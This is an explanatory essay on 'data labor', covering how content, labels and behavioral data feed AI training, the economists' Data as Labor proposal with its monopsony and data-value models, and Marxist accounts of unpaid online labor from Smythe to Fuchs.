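# Data labor: what the term means and how to tell it from consumption and free participation

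## What people contribute to technology products

The term "data labor" refers to activity by which people create or improve data that others use to make a product. It may be a paid job, such as labeling photographs, or something people do for their own reasons, such as posting a recipe or looking up a train time. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots all depend on such data, and most of the people who supply it are not paid. People disagree about whether this unpaid activity is work. The neutral term for someone who supplies such data is "data contributor."

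### Three kinds of human input

Developers of large AI models now publish summaries of their training data because the European Union's AI Act requires it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the rule is meant to provide transparency and help people exercise their rights over copyright and personal data. Developers only have to tick a size range and describe the types of website they copied from, without a full list. The summaries still show that models take in three kinds of human input: content data, requested labels and ratings, and behavioral data.

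Content data is what people write, draw, film or code, usually for other people to read or look at. Developers use it in pre-training, the first stage of training a model. Software cuts text into tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more likely. According to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, the model can predict the most likely next word in a sequence by the end of this process, and it has also learned syntax and basic facts about the world.

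OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest ranges on the form, so the true figures could be far higher. Some of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own crawler, a program that visits websites and copies their content. OpenAI dates the crawled material from about March 2013 to May 2026. Someone who answered a stranger's plumbing question on a forum in 2014 may therefore have helped train a chatbot released twelve years later, a use she could hardly have had in mind. Meta also trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

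People produce labels and ratings because someone asks for them, whereas content data already exists when a project collects it. ImageNet, a collection of pictures that laid the foundations for modern image recognition, uses both. According to *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), ImageNet's makers scraped the web for photographs that hundreds of thousands of people had already taken, then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, label them.

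Developers also use human ratings to train chatbots. Pre-training teaches a model to continue a text, which doesn't ensure that it answers questions well, so developers add a second stage. The model writes several answers to one prompt, human reviewers judge them for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. People also write sample answers for the model to imitate. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had experienced professionals create data that represents real office work. Data workers, who label, rate, write or check data for pay, do much of the routine labeling. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes how most of them find tasks on platforms such as Appen and Microworkers, and *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that, with few exceptions, the work is split into small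 tasks and paid by the piece.

Some people label data on request without earning anything for it. The reCAPTCHA test, for example, keeps automated programs off websites by asking visitors to pick out the traffic lights in a grid of pictures. According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used to rely on the test, Google bought the project in 2009 and gave it to websites free in exchange for data to train its image recognition. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Google Images, Google Books and Waymo's self-driving cars among the products that these answers improved. But since April 2, 2026, Google has handled the data only on the instructions of the websites that use the test, as Sheik (2026) announced for the company in *Switching Google’s role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor*. heise's *No more data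 collection frenzy* adds that Google may use the data only to provide, maintain and secure reCAPTCHA.

Behavioral data is the record of what people do while they pursue their own ends. When someone uses a search engine, skips the first three results and clicks the fourth, the company logs the query, the results it showed and the click. If thousands of people make the same choice, that is good evidence that the fourth result belongs higher, and the ranking system can move it up. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), deciding on remedies in the government's antitrust case against Google, quoted a trial exhibit that describes each user interaction as "another bit of training data". The court found that Google uses such data at every stage of search, from crawling the web to ranking the results. It also found that Google collects as many clicks and queries in 13 months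 as Microsoft would in 17.5 years. The court noted that user data has diminishing returns, but nobody has established where they begin.

The three kinds overlap. Conversations with a chatbot are behavioral data in the sense that people have them for their own purposes. OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on users' privacy settings and opt-outs. Reading the same conversations can also be somebody else's task. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Developers also train on synthetic data generated by earlier models, and the human contribution then lies in whatever those earlier models learned from.

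### Labor, capital and leisure

Economists traditionally divide the factors of production into land, labor and capital. Land includes all natural resources. Labor is human effort. Capital is anything people have already made and now use to make something else, such as a machine, a warehouse or a piece of software. Landowners receive rent, workers receive wages, and owners of capital receive interest or profit.

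Data is hard to classify as capital, labor or land because it resembles all three. A company stores it and uses it repeatedly, as it would a machine, but it comes from people, as labor does. One could also compare it to land, if facts about what people do are simply there for anyone who takes the trouble to gather them. The classification affects whether people can claim payment, since someone who supplied labor has a claim to a wage and someone whose behavior was merely observed does not.

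A wage is the price of labor, whether by the hour or by the piece. Consumption is the use of goods and services to satisfy one's own wants, such as eating a meal or watching a film. In the simplest textbook model, leisure is all the time a person does not sell, and each hour of it means giving up what the person could have earned in that time. If someone watches videos instead of working an extra hour for $20, an economist infers that the hour was worth at least $20 to her.

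A video platform records what a viewer watches, what she skips and when she stops, and it uses the record to choose videos for other people. Her hour of leisure therefore also produces an input to the platform's product, which doesn't fit the simple model that counts each hour as either paid work or leisure. Unpaid cooking and child care were already hard to classify because they are neither paid nor exactly leisure, but people doing them know they are producing something, while a viewer may not.

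### Eight cases

The eight situations below range from a plain job to what looks like plain leisure.

1. A data worker labels photographs for an AI company through an online platform, drawing a box around every bicycle. The platform pays her a small fixed sum for each picture.

2. A person who wants to buy a concert ticket has to solve a reCAPTCHA image test before the website lets her continue. In the years when Google trained its image recognition on the answers, her clicks on the traffic lights served as labels.

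3. A searcher types in a question, ignores the top results and clicks one further down. The search company logs the click and uses it, with a great many others, to rank results for later users.

4. A phone user drives home while an app on her phone reports its position. The company behind a traffic map combines her reports with those of other drivers to show which roads are slow.

5. A Wikipedia editor spends an evening, unpaid, correcting the article on a river near her home. Readers get a better article, and companies that train models on Wikipedia get better text.

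6. A journalist writes articles for a newspaper, which pays her a salary. A crawler copies the articles from the newspaper's website, and an AI developer trains a model on them.

7. A chatbot user receives a wrong answer about a tax deadline and types in the correct date. The developer may train a later model on the exchange if her settings and its policies allow that.

8. An employee does her ordinary work at a computer while her employer records her keystrokes and mouse movements. The employer wants the recordings in order to train a model that can use a computer as she does.

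Three of these people are paid, but only the data worker is paid for the data. The journalist is paid a salary for her articles, which her newspaper sells to readers, and the employee is paid for the job she had before the recording started.

Meta has tried the eighth case. Its Model Capability Initiative, announced to staff in April 2026, collected keystrokes and mouse movements so that models could learn tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus. Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the program, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Some feared that the data would help build systems that could replace them. Meta paused the collection in June because sensitive data had been exposed, according to Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security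 fears* (2026). It has not said whether it trained a model on the data. If it did not, the staff generated data that went into no product, and a definition of data labor has to make clear whether that counts.

Other developers draw on their own staff less intrusively. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 states that data from employees' use of internal model versions may go into training.

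### Who is working, and for whom

Which of the eight are working, and for whom? Those who are working do not always work for the company that ends up with the data. The reCAPTCHA solver dealt with a ticket seller, while Google received the labels. The journalist has an employer, but the developer that trains on her articles is usually a different firm. She may not control whether the developer uses them. OpenAI designs its crawler to respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers to stay away, but a newspaper's website belongs to the publisher.

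*Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) describes how Amazon's delivery drivers work for separate contractors, while cameras from a third company, Netradyne, film them in their vans. The data helps train the systems that monitor the drivers, though their job descriptions do not mention training AI. Williams and Miceli regard this training as a second, unpaid job. Someone else might say the drivers have one job, which their employer has allowed a supplier to film.

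People ordinarily expect a wage for labor, and in many countries it carries legal protections and a right to bargain collectively. Consumers have other protections, and volunteers may want neither wages nor a contract. Calling a contribution labor also affects what people think they are entitled to know. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews with people whose contributions feed AI training, and describes the "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw her data if she had the information and the choice. One interviewee could keep her contributions out of AI training only by giving up her work for her online community altogether.

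Data labor is an activity, while Data as Labor is a proposal economists made in 2018 that companies should recognize such activity as labor and pay for it. Whether people are working and whether companies should pay them are separate questions. A person can accept that the searcher in case 3 performs data labor and still reject the proposal, perhaps because she expects the payments to be tiny and would prefer a say in how the search company uses her clicks. Someone else may favor payment because it would draw in better data, without caring much whether a click counts as work.

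Several fields have taken up the question for different reasons. Economists have mostly asked how the quantity and quality of data would change if companies paid for it. Critical scholars of the internet had earlier used the wider term digital labor, which covers online activity, paid or not, from which companies earn money. Philosophers ask what makes an activity count as work, and official statisticians have to decide which activities count as production when they measure an economy. Computing researchers tend to be interested in what contributors could do with the idea. *Data Leverage* (2020), for example, builds on it to study how people might withhold or redirect their data to make a company change its practices.

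Researchers have not agreed on a definition of data labor. Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) noted this in *The Dimensions of Data Labor* and offered a working definition. One reason for the disagreement is that some people look at the contributor's effort and intent, while others look at what the company gained. Both approaches give the same answer for the data worker in case 1. They give different answers for the driver in case 4, who made no effort beyond driving home but still improved the traffic map.

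## The economists' case for calling it labor

Economists who call these contributions labor look mainly at what the company gains, and ask how much more it could gain if it paid. The idea came from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that companies collect valuable information at almost no cost by persuading people to give it away in return for free services. He called these companies "siren servers" and thought the middle class was losing its place in the online economy because of them. Klimes, in *A (Constructive) Critique of Data as Labor*, describes Lanier's remedy as a system of micropayments built into the internet that would pay people directly for the value their data created.

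*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a proposal for a labor market. Lanier and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, were two of the five authors. The same year, Weyl and Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, devoted a chapter of their book *Radical Markets* to the proposal.

In its broadest form, the claim covers nearly everything people do online. Lanier and Weyl, in *Should we treat data as labor?*, a short article for the Brookings Institution, list tagging a friend in a birthday picture, asking Alexa to skip a song and reviewing a barbershop, and say that "we now work all day, every day". Someone who reviews a barbershop at least means to inform other people, whereas someone who skips a song just wants to hear a different one.

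### Data as capital and data as labor

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues contrast the two ways of treating data on five points.

| | Data as capital | Data as labor |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data | The company that collects it, as exhaust from consumption | The people it comes from, who should be the main beneficiaries |
| Whom the returns should encourage | Entrepreneurs, who build new services | Ordinary contributors, who supply more and better data |
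| What people do as AI takes over tasks | Live on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, or move to work that AI does badly | Take new "data jobs", with AI as a tool that makes them more productive |
| Where people find self-respect | In leisure and in dealings with others offline | In "digital dignity", from doing useful work online |
| What companies and users owe each other | Free services for free data | A fair market, with institutions large enough to stand up to the platforms |

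The top two rows are about data as an input, and the others are about how people will live if AI displaces them. A reader can think that payment would improve the data but doubt that it would bring anyone dignity.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use history to argue that whether something counts as capital or labor can depend on how society treats it. Slaveholders, and to a lesser extent feudal lords, treated other people's work as a possession, and later reforms gave workers a claim to the value their work added. The researchers admit that their contrast between capital and labor is too simple, because companies also have to record and organize what users do and supply the computers and programmers. Nobody has measured how much of the value comes from each input, but the researchers doubt that the users' share is negligible.

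The ownership row fits badly with the other rows. Workers don't usually own what they make. A car worker gets a wage, and the factory owns the car. If people own their data, they are selling or renting out property and can ask for money without claiming to have worked.

The argument has four premises: users' activity makes the data, companies treat the data as free capital that they own, people would supply more and better data if companies paid them, and a few large buyers hold the price at zero. Economists have disputed some part of each.

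### Data as a by-product

The usual reply to the claim that users make the data is that the data comes from things they do anyway. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, build this in as an assumption. Each firm in their model has to choose a production technique, and the best technique keeps drifting, as customers' tastes do. The closer a firm's guess, the better its goods. Every sale gives it some information about where the best technique is heading, so a firm that sells more can forecast better, which improves its goods and lets it sell more again. The number of data points a firm collects is

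n = z × k^α

where k is the firm's capital, k^α is the quantity it produces, and z is a fixed number for how much data the firm can mine from each unit. Customers supply the data simply by buying.

In such a world, a wage doesn't change what people do. The driver in case 4 would take the same road home whether or not the map company paid her. Farboodi and Veldkamp find that the choices firms and households make are efficient, even though firms can reuse data and gather it as a by-product. When they add harm to third parties to their model, firms trade too much data. Lanier and Weyl worry instead that companies get too little.

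The model describes search clicks and traffic reports well, but z is a property of the firm. Farboodi and Veldkamp consider a firm that pays to raise its z by processing data better, while a customer cannot raise it by trying harder. The model therefore has no counterpart to the chatbot user in case 7, who takes the trouble to type in the correct tax deadline. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues describe a range of activities, from merely permitting access to data from ordinary consumption, through going out of one's way to correct an AI's translation, to paid labeling. The more effort an activity takes, the more difference pay can make. The by-product objection is strong for the searcher and the driver but weak for the chatbot user.

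No one in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model gives data away for nothing. A firm may rationally charge nothing for a product because the data is worth the cost of making it, which is how they explain free apps. They call this barter and think every sale involves a little of it, since a firm can charge slightly less when it also gets the customer's data. Official statistics leave out the value of the data that people exchange for products. They estimate that U.S. gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces, should have been 3% to 6% higher each year from 2003 to 2018.

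Posner and Weyl put the wage of data laborers at zero, "or more precisely" at the value of the services and entertainment that users get. So the two sides agree that users are paid in kind and disagree about whether the payment is adequate. A free service also rewards everyone alike, so a person who carefully corrects the chatbot gets the same chatbot as a person who never does.

### Whether the data costs companies nothing

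Companies don't treat most of this data as capital in their accounts. Farboodi and Veldkamp point out that a firm may count data in its book value only if it bought the data, so a search engine's book value leaves out the clicks it collects itself. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use "capital" more loosely. They say people think of data as "capital created by corporations observing willing individuals", and the income from it goes to the corporations' owners. They note that Facebook, Google and Microsoft had a market value similar to or greater than Walmart's with between a tenth and a hundredth of its workforce. They roughly estimate that wages took a small fraction of these companies' income, compared with a traditional average of 60% to 70% across the economy. This is weak evidence about data in particular, because software companies need few workers to serve many customers even when they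 collect no data.

Collecting data can also be expensive. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, a new firm may have to sell poor goods at a loss until it has learned enough to make good ones. They compare such a firm to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early days before becoming very profitable. Investors who paid for those losses have a reasonable claim to a return. This doesn't settle what the customers should get, since investors and workers both receive something in an ordinary firm.

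A deeper difficulty is that data doesn't get used up. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, call it nonrival, meaning that any number of companies can use the same driving records at once. Labor is rival because an accountant, for example, can spend a given hour on only one client's books, and the price of that hour reflects the fact that no other client can have it. Using an existing record again costs nothing, so charging for each use keeps out companies that could have used it without loss to anyone.

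How much this matters depends on how many companies could use the data. Jones and Tonetti illustrate it with self-driving cars. Each company's output is

Y = D^η × L

where L is the labor it employs, D is the data it can use, and η is a number for how much data matters. Driving produces the data, and a company may have access to its rivals' data as well as its own:

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

Here N is the number of companies, x is the share of its own data that a company may use, x̃ is the share of its rivals' data, and α is the weight of its own data relative to theirs. With 100 companies, η at 0.1 and α at 0.5, the term in square brackets is 0.5 if each company uses all its own data and none of its rivals'. If every company can use all the data, the term is 0.5 + 50, or 50.5, which is 101 times as large. Greater output also produces more data, which raises output again, so in total the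 same workers produce about 1.67 times as much (101^(0.1/0.9)).

Companies that own data may hoard it because they fear a rival will use it to displace them. Jones and Tonetti find that consumers who own the data instead weigh their privacy against the money and sell to many companies, and that the outcome in numerical examples is close to the best possible. This result assumes that consumers cannot commit to selling to only one company. Without some such obstacle to bargaining, it might not matter who owned the data at the start, because the parties could trade their way to the same outcome.

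Nonrivalry is therefore no argument against paying people, but it does affect how to pay them. Someone who spends an evening correcting a chatbot can't use that evening for anything else, even though many companies can use her corrections. Programmers likewise earn wages for writing software that anyone can copy. Paying her once for the evening and letting the corrections circulate would avoid a charge on every use, and would be closer to a wage than Lanier's micropayments are. The driver would get nothing this way, having spent no separate time on the data.

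### Whether payment would bring better data

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think that the free model gives machine learning systems the wrong examples to learn from. People give away records of their leisure, but they expect pay for their work, and their employers keep internal data private. To get around this, AI companies hire crowd workers who know little about the context, or coax feedback out of people through services such as Duolingo and reCAPTCHA. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think it would be more efficient to pay the people who know the subject.

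Developers have since begun paying for some data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that Mercor, which connects AI labs with specialists who write training data for an hourly rate, has annual revenue of $450 million. This supports the premise for data that companies commission, but it is little evidence about clicks, which those companies have not started paying for.

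In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li directly tested how contributors respond, using an online survey experiment that told some workers that data from workplace monitoring might be used to train AI models. Those workers said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade the monitoring. They also strongly favored individual ownership of their work data. These are stated intentions, and holding back because of an unwelcome use is not quite the same as contributing more because of payment. Still, the results are a reason to expect that the employee in case 8 can affect what her employer's model learns.

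### Monopsony

Companies don't pay for data, even if better data is worth paying for. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues blame monopsony, a market with one buyer or so few that each can influence the price.

Suppose a single company wants people to spend an evening correcting its chatbot, and each person's corrections are worth $10 to it. Of the ten people available, one would do it for $1, another for $2, and so on up to $10. The company has to offer everyone the same rate. At $5, five people accept, and the company pays $25 for work worth $50, which leaves it $25. At $6, six people accept, and it pays $36 for work worth $60, which leaves it only $24, because the higher rate also goes to the five who would have accepted $5. So it offers $5. The people who wanted $6 to $9 decline, although each would have done work worth $10. If several companies competed for these people, one that paid $5 would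 lose them to one that paid $6, and the rate would climb toward $10.

This explains why the rate is low, but not why it is zero. If twenty more people correct the chatbot without pay because they want it to work better, the company gets $200 worth of corrections for free. If it offered everyone $1, it would gain one more person and keep $9 from each of 21 people, for a total of $189. A higher rate would leave it with less, so its most profitable rate is zero.

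The company could escape this by paying only newcomers. Posner, in *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor*, thinks technology companies do roughly that when they hire people to label photographs, largely out of public view, while users who supply data get only the service. He adds that custom discourages people from expecting pay, so a monopsonist has much less to do to keep pay down. Spectators at an amateur softball game in a park don't expect to pay the players, though professionals earn a living from the same activity, and an amateur who asked for money would meet with disapproval. He thinks companies benefit from a similar understanding that people who use a service are consumers, not workers.

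Economists measure a buyer's power by the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%. A single buyer makes the most profit by paying a fraction e/(1 + e) of what the work is worth, where e is the elasticity. In the example above, before the twenty volunteers join, e is 1 and the company pays half. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues cite research by Dube and others that used randomly varied wages on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that people who post tasks there face elasticities well below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, a worker would get a third of the value of her work. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues expect a company such as Google to have far more power than someone who posts small tasks. They estimated even lower elasticities in a Microsoft program that gives loyalty points for Bing searches.

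The Bing result is awkward for the proposal, however. If people hardly search more when they earn points, the company can pay little without losing much data, but it also wouldn't get much more data by paying well. Payment would then mainly move money from the company to its users. Defenders of Data as Labor can answer that a count of searches doesn't measure quality, and that the estimate covers only people who were already active in the program.

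It is also unclear whether more buyers would raise the price. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) trace low prices to one person's data revealing things about other people, and they find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data* illustrates this with two very similar users. Suppose each values her privacy at $10, and either one's data reveals 95% of what there is to know about the other. Once one of them sells, the other has only 50 cents' worth of privacy left and will sell for about that. The same is true in reverse, so the platform can get both sets of data for about $1, while the two users together lose privacy they valued at $20.

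If data is cheap mainly because each person's data can be predicted from other people's, people are sharing too much of it, and an economist would want fewer contributions. If monopsony is the main reason, an economist would want more. Both explanations could be right, perhaps for different data, since it is easier to predict a click on a search result from other people's clicks than a specialist's correction from other people's corrections.

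### What one person's data is worth

A fair price for one person's data might still be tiny. The marginal value of that data is how much worse the product would be without it, and when enough people contribute, losing one person's data makes little difference. In many statistical problems, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Jones and Tonetti report that Bajari and others found such a pattern at Amazon, where sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it.

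Suppose a product's error is c/√N, where N is the number of contributors and c is a constant. If one of a million contributors leaves, the error grows by a factor of √(1,000,000/999,999), an increase of 0.00005%. If 30% leave, it grows by a factor of 1/√0.7, an increase of about 20%. Suppose also that each 1% increase in error costs the company $1 million a year.

| People who leave | Increase in error | Yearly cost to the company | Cost per person who leaves |
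|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005% | $50 | $50 |
| 300,000 | 19.5% | $19.5 million | $65 |
| 900,000 | 216% | $216 million | $240 |

A company that knew these figures would pay any one person at most $50 a year to stay. If a billion people contributed and everything else were the same, it would pay at most 5 cents. No individual has bargaining power at these amounts, because the company would not notice if she left.

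The company's loss per person rises with the size of the group that leaves, because each departure makes the remaining data scarcer. When 900,000 people leave together, the company loses almost five times as much per person as when one leaves. If it pays each person her own marginal value, it pays them less in total than it would lose if they all left together. This gives contributors a reason to negotiate as a group, which is why Posner and Weyl put their hopes in data labor unions, though they give few details. Levine (2020), reviewing the whole book in *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and E. Glen Weyl*, judged that most of its proposals use mechanisms that economists had designed for narrower purposes.

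The square-root rule treats contributors as interchangeable, which is roughly true of drivers on a busy road but not of a tax specialist who corrects a rare mistake. It also assumes a fixed task. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues accept that more data eventually adds little to any one estimate, but argue that it lets a system take on harder tasks that it couldn't attempt before. Jones and Tonetti give the example of a car that can brake in an emergency after training on a little data, and can drive on highways and in dense traffic after training on much more. If the harder tasks are worth far more, the returns to data might fall slowly or even increase.

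The evidence that data keeps its value at large scale is mixed. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues point out that a few large firms dominate the data economy, as one would expect if it did, but a social network would also attract most users because their friends are on it. On the other side, Jones and Tonetti cite a study by Chiou and Tucker, which found little sign that how long search engines keep their logs has a large effect on the accuracy of later searches.

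Marginal value also differs from replacement cost, the wages a company would have to pay people to produce the same data again. Replacement cost can be large even when no single contribution matters.

Paying individuals can even backfire. Cullen and colleagues model a firm that trains AI on its workers' knowledge. If each worker owns her data, she no longer has a reason to withhold what she knows. But each worker's sale makes the firm need her colleagues less, so it can offer them worse terms, and all the workers may end up worse off. Collective ownership gives the best outcome in the model, because workers share their knowledge and benefit from the resulting productivity. The workers in the survey, however, preferred individual ownership.

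### Rival classifications

People who think that contributors deserve money can treat data as a commodity, like wheat, instead of calling the contributors' activity labor. The price then depends on the quality of the data, not on how hard anyone worked for it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who work at Open Data Labs, describe how standard grades and futures contracts made grain from different farms tradable, and ask whether data could be traded the same way. One obstacle is that buyers have to examine data to judge it, and they can copy it once they have access.

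A market of this kind already exists for content data. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years. It was fair to say in 2018 that data had a price of zero, but that is no longer true of this part of the market. The money usually goes to whoever holds the data, however. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major deals and found that seven paid the people who had created the material. HarperCollins splits $5,000 per book equally with the author, and journalists at Le Monde get 25% of the revenue from its deals, thanks to their union. Reddit's users and News Corp's journalists get nothing from those companies' deals. If data is a commodity, this is normal, since farm workers don't get a share of the price of wheat either.

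Another possibility is to treat data as capital that belongs to users, who would license it to companies for a return, as the owner of a building receives rent. Consumer ownership in Jones and Tonetti's model works much like this. The driver in case 4 has a claim as an owner that she couldn't easily make as a worker, because an owner doesn't need to have made an effort. But this approach requires a clear answer about whose data it is, which is difficult because a record of a trip also reveals something about the passengers and the people she visited.

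Weyl came to think this was a serious problem for his proposal. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, an essay on the website of RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes ideas from the book, he writes that most data is social and that individuals cannot meaningfully own it. He regards this as perhaps the strongest case for data unions. He also regrets that the book focused on bargaining over money, since users also have an interest in privacy and in the quality of the information they see. Phenomenal World (2020) calls both the labor and property proposals "propertarian", because under both the injustice lies in missing rights over production.

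Oderinwale and Kazlauskas prefer to give data a category of its own. They write output as

Y = f(K, L, D, A)

where K is capital, L is labor, D is data and A is technology. Their reason is that data behaves like none of the other three. Many producers can use it at once, which is not true of labor, and it can go stale without wearing out from use, as a machine would. The separate term applies to the data and not to the activity that produced it. Wheat isn't labor, though growing it is, and the equation is equally compatible with the view that the driver in case 4 was working and with the view that she was just driving home.

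## Free labor in critical studies of the internet

Media scholars described unpaid activity as labor four decades before economists proposed paying for it. They began with television and drew on Karl Marx, who explained profit as what owners take from workers.

### Watching as work

Broadcasters funded by advertising give their programs away. Dallas Smythe (1977) argued in *Communications* that they sell audiences instead. An advertiser buys the attention of a certain number of people of a certain age, income and location at a certain time, and companies such as A.C. Nielsen check that the broadcaster has delivered them. Smythe compared the programs to the free lunch in an old-time saloon, which brought customers in and whetted their appetites.

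Smythe also thought that the audience worked. An advertiser of acne cream tries to convince a viewer that she has a problem, that a certain kind of product solves it, and that she should put one brand first. She then has to compare, remember and choose. Smythe counted this as work for the advertiser because it creates demand for the cream. Many readers of Marx placed the costs of selling outside production. Smythe replied that Marx had analyzed an economy in which brand names and mass advertising did not yet matter much.

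Smythe supported this with a count of hours. The average American worker worked about 70 hours a week in 1850 and 39.5 in 1960, but he calculated that commuting, second jobs, home repairs and chores had taken up most of the difference. By his estimate, the time left after sleep and these obligations had grown only from 42 hours a week to 49. In 1970 an economist at the broadcaster CBS found that the average person spent 23 hours a week on television, 18 on radio and 7 on newspapers and magazines, a total of 48 hours, though Smythe acknowledged that people often watch or listen while doing something else.

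Dallas Smythe concluded that for most people "all non-sleeping time" is work time, partly because he also counted whatever people do to keep themselves fit for their jobs. Christian Fuchs (2012), in *Dallas Smythe Today*, quotes a later text in which Smythe raised the figure to 24 hours a day. That claim is too broad to be of much use. It counts both someone asleep and someone drawing boxes around bicycles in images for a platform as workers, which doesn't help to decide which of them should get a wage.

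Other scholars tried to make the claim more precise. Jhally (1982), in *Probing the Blindspot*, thought it needed more theory. In later work, which Fuchs summarizes, Jhally argued that broadcasters sell the time people spend watching, that the program is the viewers' wage, and that viewers produce a surplus while they watch the advertisements. Göran Bolin objected that the statisticians who compile the ratings do the work, and Eileen Meehan pointed out that ratings companies prefer to measure people who are likely to spend a lot. Suppose a student and a well-paid lawyer watch the same two-hour film, and only the lawyer interests advertisers. If watching is work only when a broadcaster can sell it, the lawyer has worked and the student hasn't, although they did the same thing.

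Smythe's account also covers only media funded by advertising. Murdock (1978), in *Blindspots About Western Marxism*, took the account seriously but, as Fuchs reports, pointed to cultural industries that don't rely on advertisers. This limit matters for chatbots, since their developers also earn money from subscriptions.

### Labor that people enjoy

In early 1999, seven of the 15,000 volunteers at America Online (AOL), then a large internet provider, asked the U.S. Department of Labor whether the company owed them back wages for hosting its chat rooms. Tiziana Terranova's essay *Free Labor* (2003, first published in 2000) opens with their complaint. In 1996, AOL had more than 30,000 such volunteers, who helped it earn at least $7 million a month. That is roughly $230 a month per volunteer, though AOL's network and paid staff also contributed.

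Terranova calls what the volunteers did free labor because it was unpaid and willingly given. She distinguishes labor from employment, a point she traces to Marx and feminism. Her examples include building websites, modifying software, and writing to mailing lists or just reading them. Users also keep a website going by visiting it, because visits bring in advertising. The category therefore includes both the volunteer who spends an evening running a chat room and the person who glances at a page for a minute.

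Much of the essay is a reply to Richard Barbrook, who believed that people sharing things online had built a gift economy that would eventually outgrow capitalism. Terranova thought he overestimated its independence from capitalism. In 1998 Netscape, which made an early web browser, published the browser's code and invited hobbyists to improve it. Barbrook welcomed this as a victory for open cooperation. John Horvath noted that Netscape had just had a poor quarter and was hinting at job cuts, and he suspected that the hobbyists would replace paid programmers. Terranova accepted part of both views. She thought that people wanted to make things together and that companies had come to depend on this unpaid work.

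Terranova also wrote that free labor "is not necessarily exploited labor", and gave the example of early online communities, whose members answered each other's questions for pleasure. But AOL's volunteers also worked long hours and loved it, so willingness can't explain the difference. The difference may be that AOL made money from them. Terranova gives no rule for when a company's profit turns enjoyable activity into exploitation, and the argument since then has largely been about whether Marx's theory provides one.

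### What Marx meant by exploitation

In Marx's theory, the value of a product depends on the labor time that it normally takes to make. A worker sells her employer her labor power, which is her capacity to work for a certain period, and her wage covers what she needs in order to live and come back the next day. Suppose the goods that she buys with a day's wage take five hours to make, and she works for eight. In five hours she adds as much value as she receives. In the other three she adds value that her employer keeps, which Marx called surplus value. To exploit workers, in this sense, is to take surplus value from them. The rate of exploitation is

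e = s / v

where s is the surplus value and v is the value of the wage. Here it is 3/5, or 60%.

An employer can exploit a worker in Marx's sense even if the worker likes the job and earns a good salary. In everyday speech, exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. Marxists usually think that exploitation in Marx's sense involves taking unfair advantage, but a reader who rejects his theory can still believe that a company takes unfair advantage of its users.

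Unpaid effort doesn't produce surplus value just because it is useful. A cook who makes dinner for her family produces none, because nobody sells the dinner, but a restaurant cook does, because the owner sells her meals for more than he spends on ingredients, equipment and her wage. To show that platforms exploit their users in Marx's sense, one must therefore show that users produce something that platforms sell.

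### Fuchs's argument

Fuchs argues that they do. His argument has five premises.

1. Platforms such as Facebook sell a commodity to advertisers, who buy access to users sorted by their interests and behavior.
2. Users produce this commodity. Smythe and Jhally had trouble explaining what television viewers make, since viewing is rather passive, but platform users write posts, build social networks and leave records of what they click.
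3. Users produce it the whole time they are on the platform. Someone who drinks a can of Coke creates no value for Coca-Cola while she drinks it, whereas each minute on Facebook generates more data to sell.
4. The platform pays them no wage. It gives them free access, but they can't buy food with that.
5. The platform owns the data and keeps the profit.

Fuchs concludes that all the time users spend on the platform is surplus labor time. Employees also produce some of the surplus value, but they receive wages. *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies* quotes him as calling the users "infinitely exploited". In the formula above, s/v grows without limit as v shrinks to zero. The ratio is infinite both for someone who opens Facebook once a month and for someone who posts for six hours a day, because neither receives a wage, so it doesn't measure how much either of them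 loses.

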